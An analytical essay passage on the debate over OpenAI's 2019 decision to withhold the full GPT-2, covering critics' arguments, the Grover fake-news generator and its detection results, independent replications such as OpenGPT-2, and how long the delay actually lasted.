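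The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described a similar experience in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019). She thought the "too dangerous to release" headline was overwrought. Then she prompted the same half-size model with the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and it continued with a fluent passage claiming that they also cause brain damage. The passage ended with links to two real scientific papers, neither of which was about vaccines or autism. Mitchell wrote that she began to understand OpenAI's hesitation.

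Mitchell had needed several runs to get this passage, which also contradicts itself by saying that vaccines may not cause autism. One person's reaction to one opening is weak evidence of danger, but she chose the opening herself, so OpenAI's choice of samples cannot explain her reaction. Critics were right that OpenAI had selected its showpieces, but OpenAI had disclosed this, and the samples did not badly misrepresent the model.

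### A warning without a risk assessment

The EFF's main complaint was that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. OpenAI had published "a bullet-point list of general 'risks'" but nothing like a rigorous risk assessment. The EFF argued that keeping the model from researchers also made it harder for anyone else to carry one out.

One way to assess this complaint is to compare the information OpenAI provided in February with what a reader would need to know before accepting that the full model was dangerous.

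| Question | What OpenAI offered in February 2019 |
|---|---|
| Can GPT-2 write deceptive text? | Selected samples, some in the form of false news reports, and hundreds of raw samples |
| How often does it succeed? | A rough estimate of half the time on familiar subjects, without a definition of "reasonable" text |
| Can a user steer it towards a purpose? | A statement that a fine-tuned version could write Amazon reviews to order |
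| Is the full model better at deception than the smallest one? | Language-test scores and side-by-side samples, but no comparison on a harmful task |
| Does it save a propagandist money? | No estimate |
| Do people believe what it writes? | No experiment |
| Does anybody intend to use it? | General remarks about political groups that already harassed people online |

OpenAI thus had reasonable evidence that GPT-2 could sometimes produce deceptive text, but almost none about how someone would go from producing such text to harming people with it. It had no threat model, meaning an account of who would use the program, against whom, and what they would gain over their existing methods. Clark's remark to MIT Technology Review shows that OpenAI had tried generating malicious content, but the company published no test of misuse that others could examine or repeat.

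The missing comparison with existing tools is especially important. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and a specialist in language processing, told MIT Technology Review that people do not need AI to create fake news, because they "can easily do it". His objection does not address OpenAI's worry, which was about quantity. Lowe explained that quantity might matter because the number of people around us who seem to hold a view influences us, even when the view makes no sense.

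But Lowe was describing a program that could write unlimited text of human quality. He said he was setting aside whether GPT-2 was such a program, and later said it was hard to say whether GPT-2 had deserved this much caution. He therefore left Socher's objection unanswered for GPT-2 itself, and OpenAI had no answer to it either.

Even OpenAI's most concrete demonstration, the generator of Amazon reviews, was less alarming than it looked. Four years earlier, Lipton had built a program that wrote reviews of specified products. GPT-2 probably wrote better ones, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison, so nobody could tell how much more harm the improvement might cause.

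Clark responded on Twitter the day after the announcement. He said OpenAI wanted a conversation that would lead to better approaches, and asked who should assess the risk of a system whose abilities become known only through testing, and how. These were fair questions in February 2019, when AI researchers had no standard procedure for such tests. But they do not explain why OpenAI let reporters try the model before it arranged for outside specialists to study it. The EFF suggested that OpenAI could at least have brought journalists together with experts from inside and outside AI research.

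A better defence is that OpenAI hedged its warning. It had not claimed to have proof of danger, so critics could not fairly accuse it of inventing any. But even a hedged warning needs some basis, and OpenAI gave readers no indication of how likely serious misuse was.

The Next Web attributed part of the confusion to OpenAI's email to journalists, half of which was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing AI models in general. Either subject would have made a reasonable story, but reporters who read the two together naturally assumed that the general danger applied to GPT-2. OpenAI could have avoided this by saying plainly which of its worries were about GPT-2 and which were about later systems.

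The EFF also objected to OpenAI's description of its decision as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that someone who finds a flaw in a product keeps it secret until it has been repaired, then makes it public. OpenAI had no manufacturer to notify and no repair to wait for, and it had not set a date for publishing the full model.

The comparison with computer security was indeed poor. The EFF went further, arguing that no limited period of secrecy could reduce the risk, which would only grow as powerful institutions built their own models. That argument is less convincing, because the EFF itself wanted society to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which takes time. Its stronger point is that researchers would struggle to do this without access to the model whose text they were trying to detect.

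OpenAI's February publications most clearly support the criticism that evidence was lacking. They show that OpenAI had made a public decision on grounds that nobody outside the company could check, though they do not show that GPT-2 was harmless.

### Jokes and motives

Much of the criticism was joking. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that every new human could spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies. A Reddit user asked whether to release a model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that beginners use for practice. Another Twitter user suggested that OpenAI rename itself "AIGatekeeper". Lipton mentions other jabs from the researchers Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht.

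Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. His argument was that almost anything could be misused, so OpenAI needed to show that GPT-2 posed an unusual risk to justify holding it back. But the comparison doesn't show that the risk was small, because people take years to raise and, unlike GPT-2, can't be copied onto a thousand computers.

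The sarcasm disappointed Lowe because of its effect on newcomers. As a master's student he had been easily influenced by famous researchers, and he expected students who saw them laughing at OpenAI to conclude that thinking about misuse was foolish. He wanted the field to discuss its standards somewhere other than Twitter, perhaps at a workshop at a major conference, and to consider a "safety checklist" for researchers to complete before releasing their work.

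Other critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, was among those who called the announcement an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. Lowe did not share this view but explained the reasoning behind it most fully. The argument was that newspapers give AI research more space when they can present it as dangerous, so OpenAI could expect sensational stories if it withheld the model. Those stories would make the company better known and its work on AI safety seem more valuable. As a non-profit, it might also attract more donations.

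Some circumstantial evidence supports this theory. OpenAI arranged for journalists to publish on the same day as its own post, and gave some of them access that researchers lacked. Lipton also accused the company of repeatedly using its blog and fame to promote immature work, often by emphasising the safety angle. It had previously won coverage in the *New York Times* for showing that a program trained towards the wrong goal will behave in ways its makers dislike, a finding he considered unsurprising.

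Clark came close to confirming part of the theory on the day of the announcement, when he said that OpenAI wanted attention for the danger. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he used the comparison with a leaky lawnmower to explain OpenAI's "press strategy", which included offering journalists a "character" to bring the risks to life.

A company can seek publicity for a concern it sincerely holds, as campaigners often do. To show that the danger was a pretext, critics would need evidence that OpenAI's staff did not believe in it, such as internal messages in which they dismissed the risk or planned to exaggerate it. No critic produced any. The staff's 2018 work on malicious uses of AI is also evidence against a pretext.

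Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's researchers could have been sincerely worried by the fake articles they saw, and the company could still have used that worry to attract coverage. The Next Web likewise concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press "whether intentional or not". That verdict is about the effect of the company's methods, which is easier to establish than its staff's intentions. It is also somewhat harsh, because "manipulated" normally implies intent and experienced technology reporters could have left "too dangerous" out of their headlines. The Next Web also blamed the reporters for running good articles under bad headlines.

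Lipton suggested that reporters had their own reasons to exaggerate. They needed more and more stories for an audience that would read anything new about AI, and the blogs of well-known laboratories supplied them steadily. If he was right, even a restrained announcement might have led to lurid headlines. OpenAI would then be less to blame for the headlines, but the headlines alone do not show what it intended.

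People who were inside OpenAI have since disagreed about why it was so careful. As Nolan reported, the company said in a March 2025 account of its approach to safety that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to [its] apparent power" as practice for a time when AI might suddenly become far more capable. Miles Brundage, who had by then left the company, denied that anyone had based the decision on an expectation of sudden progress, and said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

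OpenAI and Brundage both describe the caution as sincere, but neither is neutral. OpenAI was explaining why it now preferred to release models and learn from their use, while Brundage was defending a decision he had helped to make. OpenAI also concedes something to its critics by describing the precaution as out of proportion to the model, which it had not told the public in February 2019.

Lowe asked how anyone could know that OpenAI was not mainly after influence and money, and answered "we don't". He found the company's explanation easy to believe because he knew many of the people involved, a reason strangers could not share. But he argued that the issues deserved attention even if greed had led OpenAI to raise them. OpenAI's case also lacked an estimate of costs and an experiment with readers, which sincerity could not replace.

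## The case for publishing the model despite the risk

Some of OpenAI's critics accepted that people might misuse GPT-2 and still wanted the company to publish it. They argued mainly that people can protect themselves against a text generator only if they know what it can do, and that researchers need to have such a program to study it.

### Destructive and deceptive technologies

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford language researcher and an editor of The Gradient, wrote in his open letter that OpenAI was right to worry about misuse, but he thought secrecy was the wrong remedy for this kind of technology.

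Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons and atom bombs, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop and faked video. Destructive technologies do physical damage, and knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it, so society has to restrict access to the worst ones. But he thought that even for these, refusing to publish achieves little by itself, because others will repeat the discovery within months or years unless someone also controls materials such as uranium.

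Deceptive technologies work by influencing what people believe, so Zhang thought they lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Someone who knows how easily software edits photographs will not believe that a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear is real. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to know what such technologies can do.

Zhang's main example was photo editing. Stalin had rivals he had executed removed from photographs, at a time when few people realised that photographs could be faked. Three decades after Photoshop appeared, any schoolchild could alter a photograph this way, yet Zhang thought society had emerged "relatively unscathed" because everyone knew about the software. He expected people to become equally sceptical of machine-written text.

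The example is weaker than it looks. Stalin's government controlled the press and could imprison anyone who remembered the men removed from photographs, so public ignorance of retouching explains only part of his success. Photoshop also takes some work for each picture, whereas OpenAI was worried about text generated in bulk.

Zhang's argument is also a better reason to publicise GPT-2 than to publish its weights, and OpenAI had already publicised it. Zhang anticipated this objection and replied that only specialists read OpenAI's blog, while the things people build with open code reach everyone. For example, a website of computer-generated faces had reached the top of Product Hunt, a site that ranks new products. Zhang's reply holds for most AI research, but GPT-2 was in the national press on the day OpenAI announced it.

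His remaining reasons were scientific. Releasing the weights would let researchers build on the model and check OpenAI's results, and it would avoid setting an example of secrecy for other laboratories.

### Whether scepticism protects people

Early experiments suggest that knowing programs can write does little to help readers spot machine-written text, but that practice and tools do help. Solaiman and colleagues describe one in which untrained people identified machine-written text 54% of the time, and 72% of the time with a tool that highlighted unexpected words. In another, paid online workers did no better than chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better.

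Readers who cannot tell fake text from honest text can protect themselves only by trusting all of it less. If they think a fifth of a website's comments are fake, they have to discount the honest ones too.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected to the idea that researchers should simply "warn society". They compared machine-written text with software flaws, which programmers can often fix within weeks and correct on every machine through an automatic update. Social habits are much harder to change. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe thought people would also find it a burden to adjust to untrustworthy text, and might stop believing true information.

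Zhang does not consider this harm in the letter. But nobody had measured it, and it does not clearly count in OpenAI's favour, because a company also makes people suspicious when it announces a worrying text generator and withholds it. OpenAI even hoped for some of this suspicion. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that one hoped-for benefit of the staged release was that ordinary readers had gained time to become slightly more suspicious of written text. OpenAI and Zhang both relied on readers' suspicion as a defence, but disagreed about whether people needed time to develop it.

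### Students, small laboratories and money

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, was more dismissive of the danger. "We're still very far away from the risks," she said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), and she thought it too early to withhold any research. Her main argument, which she made at the live-streamed panel in February, was that secrecy would not help even if there was a threat, because OpenAI's paper and blog post and other public work already made the model easy to reproduce.

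According to VentureBeat, she thought withholding the model would hurt students and academic researchers in marginalised communities, who had the least access to computing. In a blog post quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), she accused OpenAI of using its influence to make research "more closed and inaccessible". Sam Bowman, a New York University researcher who had seen a draft of OpenAI's post, told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise". He thought it slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long run.

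Training a copy of a model takes money, so an attacker with a government's budget may easily be able to make one when a student cannot. Withholding the weights therefore denies the model to people who can't afford to train a copy, whatever they intend to do with it.

This also shows the weakest point in Anandkumar's argument, which is that some attackers have as little money as students. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication most helps people who can use a piece of research but could not produce it themselves, and that weights are especially useful to those who cannot afford to train a model. They warned against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers. OpenAI gained little by withholding GPT-2 if the main danger was a foreign intelligence service, but it may have gained more if the danger was thousands of small-time spammers.

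A developer can partly avoid this problem by choosing whom to share the model with. Rebecca Crootof, writing for Lawfare, agreed that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones, but thought OpenAI had reduced the problem by sharing the model with trusted partners. Eric Zelikman, who supported the decision in his reply to Zhang in The Gradient, also wanted some non-profit institutions to receive the model under contract. Miles Brundage of OpenAI said in February that the company was "acutely aware" of the trade-off, but by August it had only four formal partners, all American institutions, which did very little for the students Anandkumar was worried about.

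The EFF worried that withholding the model would do harm that lasted even after OpenAI released it. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep their data and code to themselves, and they publish partly because other researchers expect it. Once a respected laboratory declines to publish, others can more easily do the same. The EFF wanted OpenAI to limit this damage by at least offering the full model to academic researchers.

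### Howard's two bad outcomes

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, took the danger more seriously than Zhang or Anandkumar. He had helped develop the methods behind GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse. He told The Verge, in a remark Zelikman quotes, that people now had the technology to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech".

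Howard wrote his essay partly in response to Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, who had asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling case for releasing the model. Howard had not seen one, so he tried to make it himself. He thought a fair case would have to engage with what OpenAI's researchers had written about misuse, which most critics had not done.

Howard expected that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to build an equivalent model, and he thought it was good that the decision left some time to prepare. Researchers had warned about language models for some time, but in his experience people did not take such warnings seriously until they saw a working example. In computer security, a "zero-day" attack exploits a flaw before the people who need to fix it have had any warning, and it can do enormous damage. Howard was not sure he wanted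 AI researchers to accept zero-day threats as normal.

Second, only people with about $100,000 to spend could use the technology on the scale OpenAI had demonstrated. Howard thought this was bad because he expected the most serious misuse to come from people with that much money. In his view, the most likely culprit was a foreign power using a text generator to expand its existing disinformation campaigns. Withholding the weights would hardly slow such an attacker, but it would keep the model from most of the people who might resist.

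Howard thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it. He expected this to work best with many people taking part, because large groups had proved better at creating than destroying, as with Wikipedia and open-source software. He also thought people needed to try the model to understand what it could and could not do, or it would remain "abstract and mysterious".

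Howard's "only" is too strong, because large websites can also catch organised abuse without a language model by looking at how accounts behave, for example when many of them share an internet address or post faster than a person can type. His point about understanding was stronger, because outsiders could not use samples chosen by OpenAI to work out how GPT-2 might fail or mislead people.

He ended undecided on whether OpenAI should release the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He thought releasing it would bring malicious use sooner, but withholding it would mean fewer defences and less understanding.

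Six days after the essay appeared, Axios quoted Howard as saying that OpenAI "did the right thing here", though it could have communicated better, and that he was not sure what alternative it had had. He later sided firmly with openness in a different dispute, arguing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that strict government licensing of AI models would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power. He had worried about power in 2019 too, but one laboratory's decision to wait is a much milder measure than a licensing law.

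### Grover, a fake-news generator built for defence

Howard had no experimental evidence that defenders needed the model, but researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence provided some a few months later. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, to study how to detect them.

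Grover has the same design as GPT-2, and its largest version is about the same size, with 1.5 billion parameters. Zellers and colleagues trained it on 120GB of news articles, together with their headlines, authors, dates and websites. A user can therefore give Grover a headline, such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", and get an article in the style of a particular newspaper, which is harder to do with GPT-2.

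The researchers also had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda websites and asked online workers how trustworthy each version seemed. The average score was 2.19 out of 3 for the originals and 2.42 for Grover's versions. The workers were mainly judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores do not show that they believed it.

To turn Grover into a detector, Zellers and colleagues trained it further on 5,000 articles it had written and 5,000 by people, then tested it on 8,000 others. They did the same with the two smaller versions of GPT-2 and with Google's BERT. These are the results for articles by the largest Grover, where guessing would score 50%:

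| Approximate size of detector (parameters) | Grover | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 350 million | 79.5% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| 120 million | 71.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover was the best defence against the text it generated, and that researchers should share strong generators. They argued that if developers kept such generators private, people would have little recourse against attackers who built their own.

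Their explanation for the result lies in the sampling method. Grover picks each word from the most likely candidates, whose probabilities together add up to a chosen share p, and never uses the rest. People sometimes do choose an unlikely word. If each word a person writes has a probability p of being among the likely ones, the probability that all n words of a text are among them is

pⁿ

When p is 0.96, the generator picks only from the most likely words that together make up about 96% of the probability. A person writing 100 words has less than a 2% chance of staying within those likely words throughout, so a text that never uses an unlikely word was probably written by a machine. A copy of the generator can detect this best because it ranks words in the same way. Raising p lets in more unlikely words, but it does not solve the forger's problem, because the text then drifts further from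 human writing as it gets longer.

The headline comparison exaggerates the advantage of using the generator itself as the detector. The paper's abstract gives 92% for Grover and 73% for the best existing detectors (70% in the full results), but the Grover detector that scored 92% was about four times the size of its nearest rival. Among detectors of similar size, Grover led by nine points for the medium versions and four for the small ones. There is no figure for the full GPT-2, partly because OpenAI had not published that model.

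Accuracy also fell when the attacker had the larger model, as the table shows for the two smaller Grover models. The 92% figure comes from a test in which half the articles were fake, and the detector would be less useful where fakes are rarer. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that the detector correctly classifies 92% of each kind. It will catch 92 of the fakes and wrongly flag 792 of the genuine articles, so about nine in ten of its flags will be false. A website could set the detector to flag only the clearest cases, but would then miss more fakes. When OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute tried Grover on text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, it caught only a small percentage, though it almost never flagged human writing. Even that detection rate might be enough to expose an account that posts hundreds of articles.

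Attackers can use a public detector too, discarding the articles it catches and publishing the others. Shevlane and Dafoe point to an experiment by the Grover team in which articles that had passed the detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

Grover also doesn't check whether an article is true. The NeurIPS reviewer who summarized the reviews of *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) called the work important and timely, but objected that it risked confusing machine-written text with false news. People also write false news, and some machine-written text, such as a computer-written basketball report, can be accurate. As more people use language models for honest purposes, a detector like Grover will become less useful for judging whether to trust what they write.

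### How the Grover team released it, and OpenAI's reply

In June 2019, Rowan Zellers and his colleagues published Grover's code and the weights of the two smaller models. At first, researchers had to apply for the largest model, and the team checked each applicant's information. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers wrote that more than 30 research teams had received it. The team published the largest model's weights openly several months later, according to Shevlane and Dafoe.

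Zellers gave three reasons for sharing Grover. It was not yet good enough to do much damage, because propagandists would still need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. A serious attacker could afford to train a larger model. Researchers also needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors. He had considered giving researchers access only through a restricted interface, but thought this would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of their work.

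Zellers also said that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired his own. His team, which made the best-known argument for sharing generators, had like OpenAI published its smaller models first and vetted the people who wanted the largest. But it gave far more researchers access, and sooner. Zellers was not satisfied with this arrangement because vetting took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. He wanted researchers to agree on common rules, perhaps by having reviewers study a smaller model and vote on whether to release the full one.

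Solaiman and colleagues accepted that publishing generators had benefits, but replied that it also "enables misuse itself" and that defences are not impenetrable. They also had evidence against the Grover team's central claim. In November, OpenAI reported that a detector based on RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, recognised the full GPT-2's output about 95% of the time.

That detector needed text from GPT-2 for training, but not the model's weights. Zellers and colleagues had similarly found that their detector did no better than guessing with only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, but reached about 78% accuracy when they added articles from a smaller version. So a developer can help defenders considerably by publishing smaller models and plenty of text from the largest, as OpenAI did in May. But without the largest model's weights, researchers cannot find out what happens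 when an attacker fine-tunes it or changes the sampling method.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that people could misuse would make the public less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm. Their argument still undermines a common assumption in the debate, that openness about a danger normally favours the defender. Richard Socher of Salesforce, for instance, first criticised OpenAI's delay by saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said the danger was a reason for openness.

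### A delay with a date

Zhang accepted a short delay between publishing the paper and releasing the code for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, so that a quick attacker could not exploit it before the public had absorbed the news. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was such a case, he wanted it to commit to a specific release date in the near future.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it released the full model nearly nine months later. A fixed release date would have let researchers plan their work and stopped the company from extending the delay indefinitely. It would also have answered part of the EFF's complaint about the term "responsible disclosure".

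The drawback of a fixed date is that a developer may discover a reason to delay after setting it. OpenAI could study how people used each smaller model before releasing the next, and could have stopped if it had found serious abuse. By August, it had moved close to Zhang's position and expected to publish the full model within months, though it still named no date. It could have announced a date in February and listed the findings that would delay the release.

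Choosing the date would have been harder, and Zhang did not say how many months he had in mind. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who published their own version of GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay by pointing out that researchers often keep software flaws secret for only about a month. But that month gives a manufacturer time to fix the flaw, and there was no equivalent fix for GPT-2. Any date would have been somewhat arbitrary, and its value would have depended on how soon someone else could publish an equivalent model.

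## Did withholding the weights buy time?

A developer who withholds a model gains time only until somebody else publishes an equivalent one. How long that takes depends on how many groups can train such a model and whether any of them is willing to publish it. OpenAI knew little about either when it made its decision. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that before announcing GPT-2, the company had been unsure whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how quickly.

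### Howard's estimate of the cost

The day after the announcement, Howard worked out roughly what a copy would cost. He started from the original GPT, which OpenAI had trained for a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 has about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. He guessed that OpenAI's faster training methods would roughly cancel out the extra passes through the training text. Amazon was renting out servers with eight processors at $7.34 an hour, so the sum for a 30-day month was

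10 servers × 720 hours × $7.34 ≈ $53,000

Howard rounded this to $50,000 and thought trial and error might double it. Someone in less of a hurry could buy eight graphics cards and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and train the model in ten months. Many groups could pay less, because most organisations working on AI already owned eight or more processors, Amazon gave start-ups up to $100,000 in credits, and Google lent its AI chips, called TPUs, to research groups that qualified.

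Howard's estimate was good. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later estimated that the company's own training run used 32 TPUs for 168 hours, which would cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip per hour. The run took a week, whereas Howard had allowed a month. Both figures cover only a single successful run. Anyone copying the model also had to collect the web pages, write the training program and find settings that worked, which takes skill as well as money.

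### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the first public attempt at a full-sized copy of GPT-2, which he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). He had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used TPUs or a transformer before. The project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and he spent €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the computing power, and its staff usually gave him more when he told them he was running short. He ended up with a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about a week.

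Leahy announced this on 6 June 2019 and said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. On 13 June he said he would keep them private.

*The hacker learns to trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that takes its title from Leahy's own post, quotes his explanation at length. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI had talked to him for about an hour. He learned that the company had debated the release more than its blog post suggested, but he still intended to publish. He changed his mind after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

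He still stood by most of what he had written in favour of releasing GPT-2 and remained largely unconvinced by OpenAI's argument about the model, but he now accepted its argument about norms. He wrote that "at some point in the future, someone will create something truly dangerous", and that by then researchers should be able to postpone a release without fearing ridicule or damage to their careers. If they penalised each other for caution, he argued, they would end up in a race to the bottom.

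Leahy had also found that his copy was poor. He measured its perplexity on three standard datasets with OpenAI's help and published the results in a short *Addendum*.

| Dataset (lower is better) | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA, the copy's perplexity was worse than the record of about 99 that GPT-2 had broken. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had missed its weakness earlier because he made beginner's mistakes in testing, such as letting test passages into the training text.

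He blamed the gap on differences in how he had trained the model. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess some of the settings, including how quickly the model should learn at each stage. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them. One reason he gave for not releasing his weights was that somebody could save a lot of computing by starting from them.

Leahy's copy was weak, so his refusal to release it is little evidence of whether people will hold back something valuable. A LessWrong commenter called the gesture purely symbolic, and Leahy agreed that it was symbolic. His failure to make a strong copy is more informative, because he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI. The details that OpenAI had kept to itself were still a real obstacle to a newcomer in the spring of 2019.

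### OpenGPT-2

In late August, a few days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized copy of GPT-2. Neither had any experience of language modelling, according to *OpenGPT-2*, the post that announced the copy.

They avoided much of Leahy's guesswork by adapting the code the Grover team had published, and kept most of its training settings. They collected the training text using the method in the GPT-2 paper, and also left out very short documents. They split the text into word fragments with a tool OpenAI had released alongside its smaller models. They tried several times to get further details from Radford and colleagues, but failed.

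Gokaslan and colleagues valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000, close to Howard's figure. Google donated the computing, as it had for Leahy. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They also prompted their model with the opening that OpenAI had used to generate a rant against recycling. Its text begins by attacking recycling and ends by inviting readers to join "the world's largest recycling network".

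The two students who replicated GPT-2 thought OpenAI's strategy could work only if replicating the model was hard and required specialist knowledge. They had done it without that knowledge, so they argued that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could too. Because other people were already working on copies and the Grover results suggested that defenders needed such models, they saw publishing theirs as a reasonable first step against future abuse.

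"Overwhelming" overstates how many people could have trained the model. The students had two professors as co-authors, free computing that few people could have afforded, and working code from a team that had already solved most of the problems. Leahy had the computing without the code, and failed. But the students' conclusion about OpenAI's strategy does not depend on the number of people who could train the model, because once one group has published the weights, nobody else has to.

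### The groups that did not publish

Other groups had made similar progress without publishing. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or say how close their copies came to the original. Leahy wrongly believed for a week that he had replicated the model, so some of these groups may also have been mistaken.

Hugging Face, a company that makes language-processing software, released a chatbot based on GPT-2 that spring but decided not to release a large model. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, pointing out that the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover were the same size. By August Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model based on GPT-2's design, more than five times the size of the full GPT-2, but had not published the weights.

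OpenAI concluded that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible". AI21's decision supports this, since the company seems to have based its limit on what others had released. The rest of the evidence is harder to interpret because companies also keep models private for commercial reasons, and Nvidia may not have been exercising restraint at all. OpenAI noted that conversations between developers were awkward because they involved proprietary systems.

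Even sincere restraint is fragile when many groups have to exercise it. Suppose that n groups have the model and that each has a probability q of publishing it in any given month. The probability that it is still unpublished after t months is

(1 − q)ⁿᵗ

If six groups each have a 5% chance of publishing in any given month, the probability that none has published after six months is about 16%. When any one of several people can take a step alone, the least cautious of them decides for everyone, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse.

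The formula treats the groups as independent, which they were not. Developers can lower q by talking to each other, as Leahy's case shows. But Shlegeris approached Leahy only because Leahy had announced his plan publicly, and most groups do not announce their plans. OpenAI could not persuade a group to wait without knowing that the group existed, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got.

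### Salesforce publishes a larger model

In September 2019, Salesforce released a model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly larger than the full GPT-2. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) described it as the largest language model yet made public. They trained it for about two weeks on 140GB of text.

CTRL is also easier to direct than GPT-2. Each training passage begins with a control code, a label for the text's source, such as "Reviews" or "Horror". The model learns to predict each word from this code and the earlier words. A user can therefore use a code to request a product review with a particular star rating. An invented web address also works as a code, and the model infers the type of site, the subject and the date from it. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that this makes it easier to produce text that is convincing in a given setting, such as a news story. Anyone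 worried about cheap disinformation in February had at least as much reason to worry about CTRL.

Keskar and colleagues had considered misuse and decided to publish anyway. They cited historical evidence that researchers' self-imposed moratoriums are an inadequate way to govern a technology with many uses. Instead, they asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release beforehand, and worked through scenarios of how people might abuse the model. They attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model.

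Salesforce prepared more than most laboratories did in 2019, which suggests that OpenAI's example had some influence, since OpenAI was working with the Partnership on AI on the same procedures. But the outside review came before publication, and the later measures depended on users' goodwill, so a spammer could simply not email Salesforce.

### How long the delay lasted

If OpenAI had published everything at once, anyone could have downloaded the full model on 14 February. The length of the delay depends on which later release one treats as equivalent to the full model.

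| Event | Date (2019) | Time since 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy's planned release, which he cancelled | 1 July | four and a half months |
| OpenGPT-2 | late August | just over six months |
| CTRL | September | about seven months |
| OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 | 5 November | almost nine months |

OpenGPT-2 is the best replication for measuring the delay, because it was the same size as the full GPT-2 and had similar scores. By that measure, withholding the weights delayed public access to a comparable model by slightly more than six months. OpenAI then kept its own weights private for over two more months, which did little to prevent people from getting one. In November it acknowledged that larger models were already available and that it had continued mainly to complete its trial of staged release.

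The six-month delay held back only people who could not train a model themselves. A government or a rich company needed about a week of computing, plus time to prepare the data and code. Leahy did most of his work in two months while learning everything from scratch. A paid team could probably have made a better copy by early summer, and would have had no reason to tell anyone.

In February, Howard and Zelikman had both forecast that the delay would last only months, and they were right. Lipton thought many laboratories could match GPT-2 sooner. He may have been right about their ability, but the public had to wait for someone who could train the model and also wanted to release it publicly.

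Restraint partly succeeded during these months, but the barrier to rebuilding GPT-2 was also low. Two students rebuilt the model with help, and several groups that had probably done so earlier chose not to publish. Without those groups' restraint, the delay would probably have been shorter, though nobody can say by how much because OpenAI did not report when each group finished. By November, Solaiman and colleagues no longer regarded secrecy as a workable defence for GPT-2, since OpenAI had already described the model and a motivated group could rebuild it.

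### Whether the announcement prompted the copying

Gokaslan and colleagues said they set out to replicate the full model because OpenAI had not released it. Leahy wrote thousands of words about why he disagreed with the company's policy. Keskar and colleagues named GPT-2 as one of the inspirations for CTRL, and Nvidia's model used GPT-2's design. The announcement and the argument over it therefore probably caused some of the copying.

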